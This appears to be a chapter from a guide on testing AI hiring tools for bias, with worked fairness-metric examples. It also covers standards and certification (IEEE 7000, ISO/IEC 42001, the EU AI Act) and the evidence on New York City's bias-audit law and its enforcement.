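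Strict ranking can also turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. If 20 men score 81, 20 women score 80, and the recruiter reads the top 20 files, the recruiter will see no women. ISO/IEC warns about this effect and suggests sampling from the top candidates instead of always taking the highest scores.

According to Napolitano, the European draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The screening company could therefore show that its scores are fair without checking who gets an interview. It should check anyway, because the recruiters' habit of reading only 20 files is part of how the product works.

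### Four rates for one hiring tool

Suppose the software screens 600 applicants from two groups, and experienced recruiters have judged every application without seeing the software's scores. Group A has 400 applicants, 200 of them qualified. The software picks 160 of the qualified applicants and 40 of the unqualified ones. Group B has 200 applicants, 60 of them qualified. The software picks 42 of the qualified applicants and 14 of the unqualified ones.

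The selection rate is the share of all applicants the software picks. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants it picks, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it picks. Precision is the share of its picks who are qualified. Each of these measures has a matching definition of fairness, which requires the measure to be the same for both groups.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Fairness definition |
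|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 200/400 = 50% | 56/200 = 28% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | 160/200 = 80% | 42/60 = 70% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | 40/200 = 20% | 14/140 = 10% | Predictive equality |
| Precision | 160/200 = 80% | 42/56 = 75% | Predictive parity |

Group B's selection rate is 0.56 times group A's. In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, so an employer below 0.8 can still defend its method as job-related, and an employer above 0.8 can still lose a case. The screening company uses the same threshold in its own rule for shortlisting women. A career-gap filter that passes 70% of women and 90% of men would break the company's rule, because the ratio is 0.78.

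Part of the difference between groups A and B comes from their base rates, since 50% of applicants in group A are qualified and 30% in group B. But the software also picks smaller shares of both qualified and unqualified applicants from group B than from group A, as we would expect if it held group B to a higher standard.

The best metric depends on which mistake does the most harm. If the main worry is that capable people miss out on interviews, the company should compare true positive rates. In fraud detection, false positive rates matter more because a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion. Precision matters to recruiters, who may come to distrust applicants from group B if many of those shortlisted are unqualified. Selection rates are useful when nobody trusts the record of who is qualified, perhaps because it comes from managers who favoured men.

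A company can use several metrics, with separate results for each group, which ISO/IEC lists as a way to get a fuller picture and prevent gaming. The team still needs to decide in advance which metric determines whether the software passes.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Suppose the company retrains the software so that group B has the same error rates as group A, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The software now picks 48 qualified and 28 unqualified applicants from group B. Group B's selection rate rises to 38%, still only 0.76 times group A's. Precision falls to 48/76, or 63%, compared with 80% for group A.

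Better programming cannot remove this conflict while the error rates stay the same. Let p be a group's base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Qualified people whom the software picks make up pt of all applicants in the group, and unqualified people whom it picks make up (1 − p)f. Precision is therefore:

precision = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

For group A this gives 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%, and for group B, 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%. The two groups have the same t and f, so the difference comes entirely from p.

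The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), in a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. With v for precision, the formula becomes:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If the software has the same precision and true positive rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ, unless everyone it picks is qualified. To give group B a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 80%, the software would have to cut its false positive rate for that group to 8.6%. An unqualified applicant from group B would then be less than half as likely to reach the shortlist as an unqualified applicant from group A.

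In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for three conditions on scores. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in the group with a score of 0.7 are qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

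If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, p. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, and suppose these averages are the same in both groups. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. For group A, where p is 0.5, this means 1 − y = x. For group B, where p is 0.3, it means 0.3(1 − y) = 0.7x. Both equations hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, in which case the tool never makes a mistake.

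Equal selection rates also have a drawback. To match group A's 50%, the software would have to pick 100 people from group B, which has only 60 qualified applicants, so its precision for that group could not exceed 60%.

The conflict between fairness measures is small when base rates are close. If 48% of group B were qualified, equal error rates would give a precision of 79%, compared with 80% for group A. The conflict also shrinks as the software becomes more accurate. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% for both groups, precision would be 95% for group A and 89% for group B, a gap of 6 points instead of 17. But a company should never promise that its product is fair on every measure. Napolitano reports that the European draft acknowledges this trade-off.

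### How much data a verdict needs

The company compares true positive rates, and the original software has a gap of 10 points. Group B's rate comes from only 60 people, so the gap could partly be luck. A standard 95% interval for the difference between two rates is:

(t_A − t_B) ± 1.96 × √(t_A(1 − t_A)/n_A + t_B(1 − t_B)/n_B)

Here n is the number of qualified people in each group. With rates of 0.8 and 0.7 and groups of 200 and 60, the interval runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the software might treat group B's qualified applicants slightly better than group A's or much worse.

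If the tolerance is 5 points, whether the software passes depends on who bears the burden of proof. It passes if critics have to show that the gap exceeds 5 points, because much of the interval lies below that. It fails if the company has to show that the gap is within 5 points, because the interval extends to 23. The company therefore needs to state which rule it will use before the test.

The European draft, as Napolitano describes it, requires the company to show that its system is acceptable. This is the better rule for a hiring tool. If critics had to prove a gap in outcomes, a company could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people, since a small sample is rarely enough to prove one.

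The stricter rule requires a lot of data. If the observed rate is exactly 80% in both groups, each group needs about 490 qualified people for the interval to stay within 5 points of zero. That is a minimum, because two samples rarely produce exactly the same rate. The company would need about 1,350 qualified people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are equal. With a base rate of 30%, that means about 4,500 applicants from group B.

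A small company may never have enough people from a small group to test whether its software meets its tolerance. It could pool data from several customers or collect data for longer. It could also accept a wider tolerance, if the people affected agree and it sets the tolerance before seeing the results. If none of this works, the bias profile should state that the company has not shown that the software meets its tolerance. The company shouldn't drop the small group from the test, because that would hide the people it knows least about.

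Some conclusions need far less data. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two selection rates runs from about 0.44 to 0.71, entirely below 0.8, so the company can start looking for the cause of the gap without waiting for more applicants.

### When the company doesn't know who is in which group

Many companies avoid collecting the group data these calculations need, partly to keep it away from the model. TS 12791 addresses this by separating training data from the labels used for testing. In its example, a credit-rating model is not given customers' gender or first names, but the company keeps gender as separate metadata to test for bias. If the team can identify a group from the data it has, it must add the label.

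The screening company could ask applicants for their ethnicity and any disability in a voluntary survey, and store the answers where recruiters and the model can't access them. Some applicants will decline, and those who expect discrimination may be the most likely to. So the team should report how many people answered, and compare the selection rates of those who answered and those who didn't.

Another option is to guess people's ethnicity from their names and addresses, but wrong guesses tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of qualified applicants and true positive rates of 80% and 70%, and the guess is wrong for 30% of each group. The measured rates would be 77% and 73%, so the 10-point gap would look like a 4-point gap and fall within the 5-point tolerance. The company should check its guesses against a sample of people who have stated their ethnicity.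 It also needs legal advice, because the guesses may count as sensitive data.

### Overlapping groups

A tool can select men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, and still disadvantage Black women. Suppose it selects 40 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so separate tests for sex and race would show no disparity. But Black women are selected at two-thirds the rate of white women. TS 12791 therefore recognises that at-risk groups can emerge where other groups intersect.

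Testing every combination of characteristics becomes impractical. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status produce 60 groups, many of them tiny. A team that tests each group separately at the usual 5% level should expect about three false alarms even if the software is perfectly fair.

The screening company could choose a few combinations in advance, using complaints, past research and what applicants said in its workshops. It could then search the rest for large gaps and treat any it finds as leads to check with new data. Where a group is too small for statistics, reading individual files may reveal more. Ten rejected applications from deaf graduates would be enough to show that the software misreads the name of a specialist school.

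### Systems that write text

A language model that summarises CVs has no selection rate of its own. TS 12791 formally covers only systems that classify cases or predict numbers, but one paragraph advises on generative systems. It recommends public benchmarks such as BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not give enough information to answer it. It also recommends prompts with very little context, such as "leader", to see what kind of person the model describes.

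The most useful suggestion for the screening company is to change only the demographic details in a prompt and compare the outputs. Suppose the team gives the model 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and asks whether to interview each applicant. The model recommends 30 applicants only under the man's name and 12 only under the woman's. The gap is 1.8 percentage points in favour of men, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.1, so it is probably real but within a 5-point tolerance. Comparing separate groups of men and women would take far more applicants to estimate the gap precisely enough to show this.

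Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the team should run some CVs twice with the same name to see how often the recommendation changes when the name does not. To compare summaries, the team can ask readers who don't know which name the model saw to rate how capable each applicant sounds.

Swapping names reveals only the effect of the name. The model could treat "James" and "Sarah" identically and still mark down every CV with a career gap. The company therefore needs both this test and a comparison of real applicants' outcomes.

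### What to do after a failed test

TS 12791 lists many ways to reduce bias, and the choice depends on the cause. If the training data contain few people from group B, the team can collect more data from that group or give the existing examples more weight. If the model has learned from biased decisions, the team needs better labels, because more of the same data will not help. The team can also train the model to reduce both its errors and the gap between groups. Or it can train many versions of the model with different settings and inputs, then compare their accuracy and bias. One version may be about as accurate as the current model and much fairer.

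Some techniques can create legal problems. One option in the specification is a separate model for each group, which can improve accuracy when the same information means different things in different groups. But since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. The team should consult a lawyer before using group membership in a live decision, even to help a disadvantaged group.

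After any change, the team should repeat the test on applicants whose results it did not use to adjust the software. The company also has to define in advance what will lead it to repeat the tests after launch, such as a new country, a new type of job or a retrained model.

### The Facebook rulings

A test of the screening software starts with the people who apply, but another algorithm may have influenced who applies. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way. France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October about the advertisements for preschool teachers and mechanics. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, and Napolitano notes that researchers had found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Neither decision has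 the force of a court judgment, and Meta rejected the French one.

Meta compared its algorithm to a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison is weak because people choose their magazines and can easily buy another. A woman on Facebook doesn't know which job advertisements the algorithm didn't show her. The algorithm may also predict her interests from what other women clicked on in the past, when few of them worked as mechanics.

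The case shows that where a company starts measuring can affect whether it detects unequal outcomes. If women make up 6% of the people who see an advertisement for mechanics, and men and women who see it apply at the same rate, about 6% of applicants will be women. The screening software could then have identical selection rates, error rates and precision for both sexes and still produce a shortlist that is about 94% male. The screening company doesn't control who sees the advertisement on Facebook, but it can record the make-up of each applicant pool, compare it with that of qualified people in the area, and warn the employer when the two differ widely.

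### Do metrics miss structural injustice?

Critics argue that fairness metrics measure the wrong thing. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for disadvantages that arise when many people and institutions follow ordinary, accepted rules, often without intending harm. Perhaps only 30% of group B's applicants are qualified because their schools were worse, or because they couldn't afford the unpaid internships that employers value. A tool with equal true positive rates would score well on this metric while passing the disadvantage on. The company might then conclude that its hiring is fair and never ask why the job requires an internship.

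Defenders can reply that people often discover structural problems by measuring. No individual user could have seen the pattern in Facebook's advertisements, and an organisation exposed it by counting views. Comparing several metrics can also help separate a tool's own errors from disadvantages that existed before anyone applied. In the example, the selection rates differ by 22 points. With equal error rates they would still differ by 12, so roughly 10 points come from the software and 12 from the base rates. The company can fix the first part by changing its model. For the second, it can ask whether its definition of "qualified" is reasonable. TS 12791 supports this by requiring teams, where appropriate, to consider the effects of labels that stand in for something they can't observe, such as ability.

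The reply justifies measuring, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. A metric can show that the base rates differ, but not whether the difference is unjust or how much one company should do about it. Equal opportunity as a metric treats the base rates as given, while demographic parity ignores them, so choosing between them means taking a position on who should bear the burden of past unfairness. The screening company should record its position in the bias profile, along with any job requirements it reviewed, because otherwise it could use differing base rates to excuse almost any gap.

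## Checking that a team and its system conform

A claim of conformance is a statement that something meets every requirement of a named standard. The claim is specific enough to check if it names the team, the product version and the edition of the standard, as in "The team that designed version 3 of our screening software met the requirements of IEEE 7000-2021." "We follow IEEE 7000" is too vague. An assessor goes through each "shall" requirement in the standard, asks for evidence, and tests it by interviewing people and sampling records. For example, they might pick one control from the value register and ask its owner to show it working.

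A company can itself claim that its team and system conform, which is called self-declaration. It can also let a customer check the claim, or pay an independent body to certify it.

### Process, organisation and product

An assessor may check the team's process, the organisation's management system or the product's results. Buyers often assume that one certificate covers all three.

Suppose the screening company's team consulted applicants before settling the design, ranked the values they raised, and traced each one to requirements and controls. An assessor finds that the team met IEEE 7000. A certifier then finds an AI policy, trained staff, impact assessments, internal audits and managers who review the results, and awards an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The team then tests the finished software on 1,500 qualified men and 1,500 qualified women. The software shortlists 82% of the men and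 73% of the women. The gap of 9 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 12, exceeds the company's tolerance of 5.

The product fails, but neither assessor made a mistake. IEEE 7000 sets no limit on the gap. The ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checked that the company had a procedure for handling bad results. Under that procedure, the head of product can release a version that misses a threshold after recording a reason and a date for the fix. If 10,000 qualified women apply before that date, the software will shortlist about 900 fewer of them than it would at the men's rate. A buyer should therefore ask for the test result and the version tested as well as the certificates.

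A good test result isn't enough on its own either. A team that never consulted anyone could pass a test comparing men and women without realising it should also have tested how the software treats deaf applicants.

### Four ways to support a claim

| Route | Who checks | Main documents | What outsiders see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration under IEEE 7000 | The company, unless a customer wants an outside assessor | Records from each process, including the value register | Whatever the company publishes | The standard is free, but the work takes staff time |
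| IEEE CertifAIEd | An assessor authorised by IEEE, then a separate certifier | Risk profile, evidence for each criterion, "Case for Ethics" | A mark and a registry entry | Depends on size and scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A certification body | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, chosen controls, internal audits | A certificate and its scope | Depends largely on the number of audit days |
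| EU AI Act | The provider itself, for most systems in Annex III | Technical documentation, quality management records, declaration of conformity | An entry in an EU database | No certifier's fee, but the work takes staff time |

IEEE 7000 sets out the outcomes, tasks, inputs and outputs of five processes, so an assessor can work through them in order. The last process, transparency management, covers how the team shares information about its work. According to the notices in the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition, IEEE does not provide interpretations of its standards. If a customer thinks, for example, that the team should have interviewed more than six applicants, the two companies have to settle the matter themselves, preferably in the contract.

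CertifAIEd is IEEE's certification programme for AI products, with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes four steps. An assessor agrees the scope with the company, and together they draw up a profile of the product's ethical risks and benefits, which determines the criteria that apply. The company then collects evidence for each criterion and writes a Case for Ethics, a document explaining how the product meets the criteria. A separate certifier reviews the case before granting the mark.

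The assessor helps the company understand the criteria and comments on its evidence, so the certifier's review is an important safeguard. IEEE says the programme assesses ethics governance during design and implementation, so buyers still need to ask for test results. Vienna was the first city to earn the mark.

IEEE also offers a lighter assessment with a similar name. A trained individual reviews the product, and the company can pay $499 a year for a registry listing with the logo "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". Upgrading to full certification costs $2,999, minus the listing fee. IEEE states that the lighter assessment does not meet its certification requirements, but a hurried buyer could easily confuse the two.

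ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements the general rules for certifiers of management systems with requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know. Under the general rules, a certifier cannot sell a client advice on building the management system it will audit. The certifier examines the company's documents and then its practice. It returns at least once a year, repeats the full audit every three years, and does not publish its audit report.

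Some large suppliers, including Amazon Web Services in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, announced certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. A buyer should read the scope first, because a certificate for a supplier's cloud services may not cover its hiring software. The buyer should also check that a national accreditation body has approved the certifier for this standard.

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For most of them, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems. The provider has to keep the documents for ten years, and authorities can demand them. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.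 Napolitano points out that without an outside check before release, uncovering discrimination will depend on someone taking the initiative to look for it.

### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the published figure could help someone sue it for discrimination.

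For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched 391 employers' websites in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to people who apply.

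These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only when an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software, and only one might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said it did not. The law firm Fisher Phillips confirms that employers can properly consider themselves exempt if human managers play the main role in decisions.

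Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance." An employer that has posted no audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have decided to hide a bad result. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool.

An employer that uses the screening software could truthfully say that a recruiter chooses whom to interview, and outsiders would not know that most files go unopened.

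Employers' discretion probably also affects which results become public. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. In interviews for a companion study, however, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. This is what we would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though it doesn't prove that they are.

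The law may also have discouraged some employers from using the tools, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. It is unclear whether this benefits applicants, because the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit comparing only men and women would have missed them.

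Many of the audits reveal little about an employer's own hiring. The city's rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one of the screening company's customers sets a high cut-off and shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 110 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.55. The other customers together shortlist 4,500 of 9,000 men and 4,400 of 9,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the customer with the large gap could post that figure.

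Another problem is the measure used for tools that score applicants. The auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. Those shares could be equal for men and women even if nearly all of the recruiter's top 20 applicants were men.

Auditors may use "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit can't show how the tool treats anyone. The city's rules leave auditors a lot of freedom. As Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

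Missing data is the most common problem. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and left them out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and there are x applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

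The lower limit is the ratio if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the ratio if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 360 of 800 women, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. If those 200 were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12.

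Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones. An employer could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknown applicants its tool selected.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

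The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

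Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it could benefit from stricter enforcement. They report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it refused to research why it got so few complaints or to set up its own way of looking for violations.

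The department received only two complaints in the period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The low number is weak evidence that employers are complying, because rejected applicants may not know that software was involved. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

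Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a new research division, and more money and staff. The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But pricing and subscriptions are also priorities, so it is too early to tell how much attention hiring tools will get. A council bill from May 2026 would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI.

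### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for efforts to look ethical without changing anything that matters. Certificates are easy to use this way because a company chooses the scope, pays the assessor and can display the mark without publishing the evidence. IEEE promises in its brochure for CertifAIEd that certification will help companies "project an image of responsibility" and reduce their liability.

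In New York's audits, for example, one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure. A software vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

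Defenders of certification reply that it produces records that auditors and courts can test. The New York evidence supports this too. Employers had posted their audits, so the Comptroller's staff could find problems that the city had missed. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data because the law requires auditors to report how many people they left out.

Employers' reluctance to publish also suggests that the records matter. Wright and colleagues point out that a low ratio could help federal regulators or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. The risk from federal regulators has fallen since President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

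But the same fear gives employers a reason to hide their audits or claim that the law does not cover them. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring every employer that uses such software, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a short statement. It could also make employers send audits to a public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

Courts can limit companies' discretion as well. The SCHUFA case began when someone challenged a refusal of credit. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. So a company that produces scores can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to a human who makes the final decision.

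On balance, certification is useful to outsiders mainly when they can get the records behind it. If the audit report is secret, certification may still improve a company's internal work, but a rejected applicant can't check whether it has.

### Signs of empty compliance

A reviewer who can see the records can check for the problems in this table, most of which appeared in New York.

| Sign | Check |
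|---|---|
| The certificate covers a different product or department | Compare its scope with the product's name and version |
| The audit used invented data | Ask where the data came from and repeat the test on real applicants |
| Results leave out many people | Recalculate the ratios using the range for missing data |
| Two employers published identical figures | Ask for results from each employer's own applicants |
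| The test used a different cut-off from the one recruiters use | Recalculate at the point where recruiters stop reading |
| A new audit replaced the old one at the same web address | Look for an archived copy and compare the dates and data |
| The assessor has never reported a failure | Ask for an anonymised example of a failed assessment |
| The company says the law does not apply | Watch a recruiter work and count the files nobody opened |

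A single sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, identical figures may come from pooled data, which the city allows. But the company should be able to explain this and provide the separate results.

### Monitoring after release

Software that passes its test can fail later, for example when a customer raises the cut-off. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring those systems after release and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

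The screening company's live data will include how many men and women it shortlists, but not how many qualified applicants it rejects, because nobody reads the rejected applications. To find out, the company could take a random sample of all applications every few months and ask experienced recruiters to judge them without seeing the scores. Reading 500 applications at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. The company may need several rounds to find enough qualified applicants to compare men and women reliably.

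Between these reviews, the company can track selection rates for each customer as an early warning. If it tests for a difference every month at the usual 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12), even if nothing is wrong. After an alarm, it should therefore test again on new data before changing the model. The company should also track complaints and how often human reviewers reverse a rejection.

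All this depends on information that customers hold, so the contract should require them to report their cut-offs and the outcomes for each group, and to tell the company before they use the software for a new purpose. The monitoring plan should also name someone who can suspend the software for one customer or withdraw a version altogether, and state which results would require them to do so.

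## Judging whether following a standard improved the system

A company can conform to IEEE 7000, pass its own tests and still not know whether the standard helped. Suppose the screening company adopts the standard, and a year later the gap between the shares of qualified men and women it shortlists has fallen from 9 percentage points to 4. In the same year, the company bought better training data and hired a new data scientist. To tell whether the standard contributed to the improvement, the company would have to know what the software would have been like without the standard.

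No published case shows whether following a standard improved the system. The three best-documented uses of IEEE 7000 or its draft provide some evidence about how teams design, but very little about what happened to users.

### The telemedicine start-up

In a 2019 case study, two years before IEEE published the standard, Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar tried the early phases of the method on the Viennese telemedicine start-up. The students listed 54 possible value violations, but Spiekermann and Winkler concede that the managers were not very willing to change a business purpose they had already fixed.

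We don't know whether patients benefited from the help desk that the chief executive preferred. Spiekermann and Winkler give no figures for how many uninsured patients saw a specialist or how long they waited. We also don't know how many of the 54 violations the company's own staff would have foreseen without the standard. Any telemedicine company knows that health records can leak, so a fair count of what the standard added would leave out violations as obvious as that.

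People may also find a harm and not act on it. In *Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023), students analysed the telemedicine platform, the courier app or the smart teddy bear, and were then asked whether to invest in it. They were optimistic overall and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written themselves, which Bednar calls a "pro-technology innovation bias". The students had no money at stake and no manager pressing them to launch, so a real product team might find it even harder to take its own warnings seriously.

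### UNICEF's Yoma platform

Yoma is an online platform that connects young people, mostly in Africa, with training and work. In 2021, after a project had applied the method to Yoma, Spiekermann interviewed the platform's chief technology officer. The officer said the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and that they would "definitely use it again" because it put stakeholders' interests ahead of a "founder-mentality".

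The percentage is hard to interpret because it could refer to the features, the meetings or the order of the work, and there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. It also describes how people design a system, so it doesn't mean the product improved by 80%. The wish to use the method again is more informative, since the student teams that tried RESOLVEDD all wanted to drop it. Still, the officer was talking to one of the method's creators, and people tend to be polite when they do that.

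WU Vienna, where Spiekermann works, makes a stronger claim. Its *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW and UNICEF "successfully tested" the standard, and that Yoma, a related UNICEF project for young people in Africa, won an award in 2023. It doesn't explain what counted as success. For Yoma, it would help to know whether more users found work, or whether fewer gave away personal data they would rather have kept.

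### Vienna's citizen portal

Mein Wien is a website and app that residents of Vienna use to access city services. According to EIPA's *MyVienna (MeinWien)*, the city launched it in November 2021 but did not begin analysing its values under IEEE 7000 until October 2024. More than 15 city experts, from fields such as data protection, health and social affairs, spent three days that month on the analysis. They identified about 200 "value constellations", which the city planned to turn into system requirements.

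Stadt Wien's *Digitale Agenda Wien 2030* (2025), a progress report from March 2025, lists the project as still under way and mentions no change to the portal. It announces a full report for early 2026, but there seems to be no public account of which requirements the developers have built since. Stadt Wien also mentions only its own experts as participants, so it is unclear whether any residents had a say.

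The wiki article *Value-based engineering* says Vienna was aiming for at least one certification against IEEE 7000, but the Mein Wien portal does not appear to have one. Vienna does hold IEEE's CertifAIEd mark, which IEEE announced in November 2021. RAI Toolkit's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna* explains that this mark belongs to a different scheme and covers a different product, an AI system that sorts incoming customer requests. Austrian Standards, the national standards body, also certifies individuals in value-based engineering, but a certified person could work on the portal without anyone having assessed the portal itself.

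The city's available results measure use. OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in government, cites 390,000 app downloads and 150,000 subscriptions to real-time information. These figures show that people want city services on their phones, but they don't measure how well the portal protected residents' privacy.

Mein Wien could still become the most useful of the three cases. The portal had been running for years before the workshop, so the city can compare it before and after each change, as long as it measures the portal before the developers start. The city could pick a few of the 200 constellations and check, for example, whether residents understand who sees their data.

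### Who produced the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who helped create the method. Spiekermann conducted the Yoma interview and supervised Bednar's research. According to WU Vienna's *Value based Engineering Dissemination*, her institute also paid for a project to spread the method, and that project led to the certification scheme for individuals. Inventors usually run the first tests of a new method, and none of this is improper. But inventors are likely to be better than most people at using their own method, so an ordinary team could get worse results even if every published result is accurate.

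The evidence also consists mainly of interviews and counts of ideas. Spiekermann and Winkler write that the method detects ten times more harms than ordinary development, citing an early version of the student experiments. In the published version, the students' ordinary plans listed no harms, so the ratio can't be calculated. Spiekermann and Winkler also cite these experiments as "three case studies" in support of greater creativity, and a reader could easily mistake them for three more companies.

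There appears to be no independent evaluation of whether IEEE 7000 leads to better outcomes for users. The published cases are reasonable evidence that the standard changes what a team discusses, and weaker evidence that it changes what the team builds. They don't show whether it makes users better off.

### Why a proper test is so hard

*A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (Winkler, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Spiekermann supervised, explains why better evidence is missing. The only convincing test at present would be to develop the same software in parallel with different frameworks and compare the effects of the finished products. Nobody has done this because it would cost too much and because it is almost impossible to control for differences in people's motivation, skill and commitment. If one team used IEEE 7000 and built a fairer hiring tool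 than a team that didn't, the reason might be that its engineers were more skilled.

Winkler therefore first compared IEEE 7000 with value sensitive design on paper, checking whether each framework had the theory and methods to carry out eight tasks, such as identifying stakeholders and translating values into requirements. IEEE 7000 was stronger on ethical theory, documentation and working conditions. Value sensitive design was better at identifying stakeholders and easier to combine with agile development.

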